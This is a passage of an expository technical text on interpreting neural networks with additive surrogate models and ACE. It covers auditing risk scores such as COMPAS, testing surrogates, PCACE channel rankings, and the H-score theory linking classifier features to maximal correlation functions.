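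Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of this rule would require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Additive students were as accurate as the network on pneumonia and credit, which supports Rudin's argument. The bike rental results don't support it, because additive models lost a lot of accuracy there even with pair terms. Some other interpretable model might do better on bike rentals, but an analyst would have to find it, and Rudin acknowledged that building such models can take considerable effort and expertise.

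### Auditing a model already in use

Rudin's advice helps people who are choosing a model, but it is less useful to someone who wants to examine a score that a court or lender already uses and won't replace. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) designed a method for this situation in *Distill-and-Compare*. They assumed that the auditor can't query the model but has a set of cases with their scores and true outcomes.

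The auditor trains one additive model to reproduce the scores and another, on the same cases and features, to predict the outcomes. Because both models are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract a feature's curve in one model from its curve in the other to see where the feature's relationship to the score differs from its relationship to the outcome. Tan and colleagues first applied a monotone transformation to two of the four scores they studied to align them with the outcomes. This transformation resembles ACE's θ, except that they chose it using the outcomes and fixed it before fitting the curves.

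Researchers tested the method on two scores whose inputs were known. One was a published rule for estimating whether a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. The rule gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity and one for a bulge in clothing. The student model had about 40 features available and recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for everything else.

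The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police said it used eight of the 16 available features. The student's curves were essentially flat for the other eight, including race and sex. The model trained on outcomes used those eight, so they contained information the student could have picked up by mistake.

COMPAS was harder to imitate, and every student, including a random forest, had a typical error of about 2 or more on the score's ten-point scale. Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked some of the inputs to COMPAS. If a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome, the models of each should make larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores. Adding 3,000 people to the training data barely improved the student,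 which also suggests that a lack of cases was not the main problem.

The COMPAS student assigned higher risk to African Americans, and lower risk to white people, than the outcomes seemed to justify. Because the student had low fidelity and features were probably missing, this result doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Tan and colleagues offered several possible explanations for such differences and said only further tests could distinguish between them. They treated a difference between the curves as a reason to investigate, and Rudin's objection doesn't seem to rule out that use.

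They also included features such as race that a model's developers may have left out, since a score can disadvantage a group without taking race as an input. But an auditor should be careful with a flat curve, because the student can give one to a feature the model uses if another feature is nearly identical. The Chicago result is more convincing because the police had stated which features they used.

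### Testing a surrogate

The most direct test of the response claim is to change one feature in real cases, run each altered case through both the network and the surrogate, and compare the changes in their outputs. As with fidelity, the comparison has to be in the original units.

The analyst should look at individual cases as well as the average. In the loan example, adding a missed payment changes the network's output by 1 for 90% of applicants and by 0 for the rest. The average change is 0.9, exactly what the student predicts, so only the individual changes reveal the interaction. Similarly, the rising curve that Tan and colleagues checked in their credit network described 30% of cases poorly.

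When two features are nearly copies of each other, it helps to change each one alone and then both together. If a network uses only floor area, changing the number of rooms alone leaves its predicted price unchanged, whatever the surrogate's curve for rooms looks like. Small changes are safer because they keep the altered house close to real ones.

A surrogate also needs testing on populations other than the one used to fit it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets, then simplified the part of each model that determines which earlier bracket it attends to. Keeping as few as four dimensions of that part's internal representation left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still worked almost perfectly, but the simplified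 version often gave different results.

Another simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training. A surrogate can therefore make a network look worse or better at handling new inputs than it is. These simplifications were edited copies of the original networks. An ACE student shares none of its teacher's parts, so there is even less reason to expect it to behave like its teacher on unfamiliar inputs.

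If the analyst also refits ACE on the new population, a change in the curves beyond sampling error suggests interactions or concurvity. The comparison must account for the scaling of θ, because ACE gives θ a variance of 1 in each population, which can stretch all the curves even if the network is exactly additive on the transformed scale.

Refitting on new samples from the same population shows how precisely the query points determine the curves. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, addressed this problem for decision trees, whose structure can change completely when the data change slightly. Their method has the teacher label more points until repeating the procedure would very probably choose the same split. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) extends the idea to other kinds of student. *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026) instead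 adds random noise to the fitting problem for each local student and checks which features remain in the student.

If new queries are not available, the analyst can draw cases with replacement from the existing ones and refit. Each draw should take a whole case, with its inputs and output together. Keeping the inputs fixed and shuffling only the errors would assume that the model has the right form. On data about homelessness in Los Angeles, Buja and colleagues found that resampling whole cases gave standard errors between 0.6 and 1.8 times the conventional ones.

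Curves that are stable across refits can still misrepresent the network. If two features are identical and ACE always updates x₁ first, it assigns x₁ the whole effect in every sample, so the refits agree even if the network uses x₂. The analyst should therefore also vary the order in which ACE updates the features.

Finally, an analyst can test the procedure on a network whose rule is known. Tan and colleagues added 1 to the recorded bike rentals whenever humidity was between 55 and 65, then retrained the network. A matching bump appeared in the student's humidity curve. In their simulations with known curves, they also used the students to predict the inputs on which each network would do unusually well or badly. The large network's error was 0.17 on the inputs expected to be hard, compared with 0.14 overall, and the small network's was 0.42 on the inputs expected to be easy, compared with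 0.48 overall. These differences are modest but in the expected direction, which suggests that the curves described the networks and not just the data.

The simulations were a fairly easy test, because the features were independent and most of the function was additive. A harder test would include strong interactions and pairs of nearly identical features. A network trained on data from a known rule could learn to use either feature in such a pair. To know which one the surrogate should use, the analyst would have to set the network's weights by hand or fit the surrogate to a formula instead of a network.

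## ACE applied to a network's hidden units

An ACE surrogate uses only a network's inputs and outputs. Some researchers have also run ACE on the activations of hidden units to find which units vary most closely with the output. Others have shown that, under certain conditions, training a classifier finds the same functions as ACE.

### How PCACE ranks channels

In 2021, Casacuberta, Suel and Flaxman published *PCACE*, a method for ranking the units of image classifiers. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces an *activation map*, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each part of the image matches the filter. A filter together with its map is a *channel*. The image classifier VGG-16 has 4,224 channels, and the researchers wanted a principled way to choose which to look at.

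Their method scores one channel at a time:

1. Run a set of images, usually all of one class, through the network. For each image, record every entry of the channel's activation map and the score for the correct class before the softmax.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the entries with a smaller number of weighted sums, chosen to keep as much of the entries' variance as possible.
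3. Run ACE with these sums as the features and the class score as the output.
4. Take the absolute value of the correlation that ACE reports.

In their handwritten-digit example, the first-layer maps measured 26 by 26, which gives 676 predictors. They used 500 training images of each digit and produced a separate ranking for each digit.

ACE took too long to run on the raw activations because there were so many predictors and images, and it stopped with an error when very small activations led to a division by zero. PCA solved both problems. Standardising each entry does not always prevent the error, because an entry with the same value in every image has a standard deviation of zero.

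PCA also changes what ACE can fit. If two neighbouring entries have equal variance and are positively correlated, their principal components are their sum and their difference. Suppose both entries are 0 or 1, and the score is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. When the four combinations are equally likely, ACE can explain none of this score from the entries themselves, as in the coin example. But the score is 1 exactly when the sum is 1, so a single curve for the sum fits it perfectly. However, the curves no longer describe individual entries. PCA also ignores the class score, so it may discard a component that varies little but determines the score.

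### What the rankings showed

For the digits, many of the highest-ranked channels responded to edges, corners and the area around the digit instead of its overall shape. These channels were almost inactive on artificial images made by *activation maximisation*, which adjusts an image step by step to maximise a chosen score or activation.

The results were similar for photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers used 300 images per class and two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. For Egyptian cats, the second-ranked channel in ResNet-18's first layer responded to whatever was next to the cat, while a channel that consistently responded to the cat itself ranked last.

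They also applied ACE to a version of ResNet-18 that estimates nitrogen dioxide levels from street photographs of London. The second-highest-ranked channel detected trees, even small ones, although ImageNet has no class for trees. They concluded that trees are probably among the best predictors of pollution. However, all 300 photographs came from the most polluted tenth of the city, so the ranking concerns differences among very polluted streets. Other features may separate polluted streets from clean ones.

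### Reasons for caution

Casacuberta and her co-authors checked the rankings mainly by visually comparing the top channels with the artificial images and with *class activation mapping*, which highlights the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The methods mostly disagreed. The researchers took this to mean that correlation and gradient-based methods give complementary information, which is possible, but disagreement is not evidence that the ranking is right. They did not test whether removing the top channels made the network worse, and they left pruning experiments to future work.

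The correlations are also puzzling. For ImageNet, PCA halved the size of the matrix that went into ACE, which should still leave many predictors for 300 images. With 150 predictors unrelated to the score, a linear regression would reach a correlation of about 0.7 on the images used to fit it, and ACE is more flexible. Yet the highest value in the first layer of VGG-16 was about 0.32. A few channels also had negative correlations before the absolute value was taken, although a maximal correlation cannot be negative. The reported numbers are therefore probably not the maximal correlation between the score and the full set of components.

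Even a correctly computed correlation would not show that the network uses a channel. Suppose a network's cat score is A + 3C, where A and C are the activations of two channels. On cat images, A varies between 0 and 2 with an average of 1, and C is always 1. A third channel, B, always equals A but does not affect the score.

| Channel | Correlation with the score | Average change in the score if the channel is set to zero |
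| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | None, because it does not vary | −3 |

B ranks as high as A even though the network doesn't use it. C matters most but has no correlation, because every image in the sample is a cat. This could be why the channel that consistently responded to the cat ranked last. A ranking based on images of one class shows what correlates with the score within that class, which may have little to do with how the network distinguishes cats from dogs.

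Other work has found a similar gap between what a unit responds to and how much the network depends on it. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) cites several studies showing that a network can lose the neurons most selective for a concept and still recognise it. Ahmad (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, measured the effects of neurons by changing the network's weights or filters. Bocini (2025), in a thesis on evaluating neurons, scored statistical selectivity and causal impact separately. By that distinction, PCACE provides only a statistical score.

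### Why a classifier's features can match ACE's functions

*An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) provides the theoretical link by showing that when inputs and labels are only weakly dependent, the features in a classifier's last hidden layer match the maximal correlation functions.

Let s(x) be the list of k features that the network computes for input x, and v(y) the list of k weights for class y. The network multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products to get s(x)·v(y), and adds a constant for the class. The softmax then turns the results into probabilities. If the input says little about the label, s(x)·v(y) is small. Since exp(t) is close to 1 + t for small t, the predicted probability is approximately

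P(y)(1 + s(x)·v(y))

when the features and weights average zero and the constants have their best values. The true probability of class y given x can be written in the same form:

P(y)(1 + i(x, y)), where i(x, y) = P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y)) − 1

Training therefore pushes s(x)·v(y) towards i(x, y). Huang and colleagues showed that, up to a constant and very small terms, the usual training loss is half the average squared difference between the two, with x and y drawn independently. The best k features are then the k leading maximal correlation functions of the input, or mixtures of them.

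With a single feature, the best feature s(x) for fixed weights is proportional to E[v(Y) | X = x], and the best weight v(y) for a fixed feature is proportional to E[s(X) | Y = y]. These are ACE's two updates, apart from the scaling. Huang and colleagues describe ordinary network training as alternating between them, but training usually changes all the weights a little at a time, so it seems safer to say that the two procedures have the same solution.

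This version of ACE treats the whole input as one variable, so s(x) can combine pixels in any way. The result is therefore not evidence that a sum of curves can reproduce a network.

### The assumptions

The proof assumes that:

- inputs and labels take a finite number of values;
- they are only weakly dependent;
- the hidden layers can compute any function of the input;
- training reaches the lowest possible loss.

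Weak dependence is the hardest assumption to accept. The proof measures dependence by the sum of the squared singular values of the matrix described earlier, and this sum has to be close to zero. If the input determines the label, every singular value is 1, so the sum is 9 for ten digits and 999 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The theorem applies to the training data, not to the wider population, and in a training set where every image appears once, with one label, the image determines the label.

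In a two-class example with strong dependence, the maximal correlation function is the probability of class 1 given the input, shifted and scaled, but a one-feature network that fits the probabilities exactly must learn the logit of that probability, also shifted and scaled. The table compares the two functions at three inputs, with each function rescaled to be 0% at the first input and 100% at the last.

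| Probability of class 1 at the three inputs | Position of the middle input in the maximal correlation function | Position in the network's feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 | 82% | 48% |

In the first row, the input hardly affects the label, and the two functions agree. In the second row, the two functions have clearly different shapes, although each can be computed from the other.

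*Dependence Induced Representations* (Xu and Zheng, 2024) proves a more general result that does not require weak dependence. For a large family of training losses, including suitably regularised versions of the usual classification loss, the best features are transformations of the maximal correlation functions. The transformation depends on the loss, and in the example above it is the logit.

This is weaker than equality and means only that two inputs with the same label probabilities get the same features. If the input determines the label, all images of a class get identical features, which Xu and Zheng connect to *neural collapse*, a pattern other researchers had observed in trained classifiers. PCACE would have nothing to measure in a fully collapsed network, because every cat image would get the same cat score.

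The assumption about what the hidden layers can compute also matters. Huang and colleagues found that a layer with limited flexibility moves towards the closest function it can produce, so even with weak dependence the network may settle on features other than the maximal correlation functions. The journal version, *An Information Theoretic Interpretation to Deep Neural Networks* (2022), notes that with enough flexibility, different training runs can produce different weights that compute the same features.

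### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested the theorem on a small problem. They generated a random joint distribution for an input with eight values and a label with six, and drew 100,000 samples from it. They then trained a one-feature network that could represent any function of the eight values. Its feature, weights and constants closely matched the theorem's predictions. In a second test, they fixed the output weights and trained a hidden layer of three units on four given inputs. The hidden weights also agreed with the theory.

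They also computed a quantity called the *H-score* for nine ImageNet classifiers. It measures how much of the dependence between input and label a set of features captures. Here are six of the nine:

| Network | H-score | Corrected H-score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 148.3 | 41.9 | 64.2% |
| MobileNet | 45.9 | 42.6 | 68.4% |
| DenseNet201 | 89.1 | 73.5 | 74.4% |
| InceptionV3 | 181.2 | 162.9 | 76.3% |
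| Xception | 179.8 | 162.2 | 77.5% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 241.1 | 198.1 | 79.1% |

The correction subtracts the number of parameters divided by the number of training images. The corrected scores rank all nine networks in order of accuracy, except that Xception and InceptionV3 are swapped. Without the correction, VGG16 scores higher than two of the more accurate networks. The correction removes 106 of VGG16's 148 points, so much of the agreement with accuracy comes from counting parameters. The comparison shows only that a corrected measure of dependence roughly tracks accuracy. It doesn't test whether any of these networks learned the maximal correlation functions.

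### Training networks to find the functions

ACE's averages are impractical to estimate when X is a whole image, because a smoother has few close neighbours to use. Xu and Zheng (2023), in *Neural Feature Learning in Function Space*, instead trained one network f on the input and another, g, on the output. The two networks together maximise the H-score, which for a single pair of functions with mean zero is

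E[f(X)g(Y)] − ½ E[f(X)²] E[g(Y)²]

The first term is larger when f and g vary together, and the second stops them from growing without limit. The highest possible value is σ²/2, where σ is the maximal correlation, and f and g reach it when they are suitably scaled maximal correlation functions. Both terms are simple averages, so they can be estimated from small batches of data and the networks can be trained in the usual way.

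The H-score alone can't separate several functions learned at once, because different mixtures of the same functions have the same score. Xu and Zheng therefore add up the scores for the first function, the first two, the first three, and so on. This total is highest only when the functions are in order of correlation and each is uncorrelated with the ones before it. Xu and Zheng also warn that functions learned from a finite sample reflect that sample. A flexible enough network could reach a correlation of 1 on any set of distinct images, just as an unsmoothed θ can.

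Recent papers apply the same idea to other problems. *Multimodal Functional Maximum Correlation for Emotion Recognition* (2025) looks for shared patterns in several kinds of physiological signal, and *Time-Series Classification with Multivariate Statistical Dependence Features* (2026) uses a pair of networks to extract features from time series. *Fourier Preconditioning for Neural Feature Learning* (2026) uses the H-score to relate current data to future data. The theory still often relies on weak dependence, as in *Universal Distributed Feature Extraction Complementary to Side Information via H-Score* (2026).

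Of these, *A Stable Neural Statistical Dependence Estimator for Autoencoder Feature Analysis* (2026) comes closest to studying hidden units. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a few features and then reconstructs the input from them. The paper estimates the dependence between the data and these features, and plots the functions it finds as curves when they have one input and as heatmaps when they have two. A function of thousands of pixels can't be plotted this way. It is also a neural network, so it is no easier to interpret than the network being studied.
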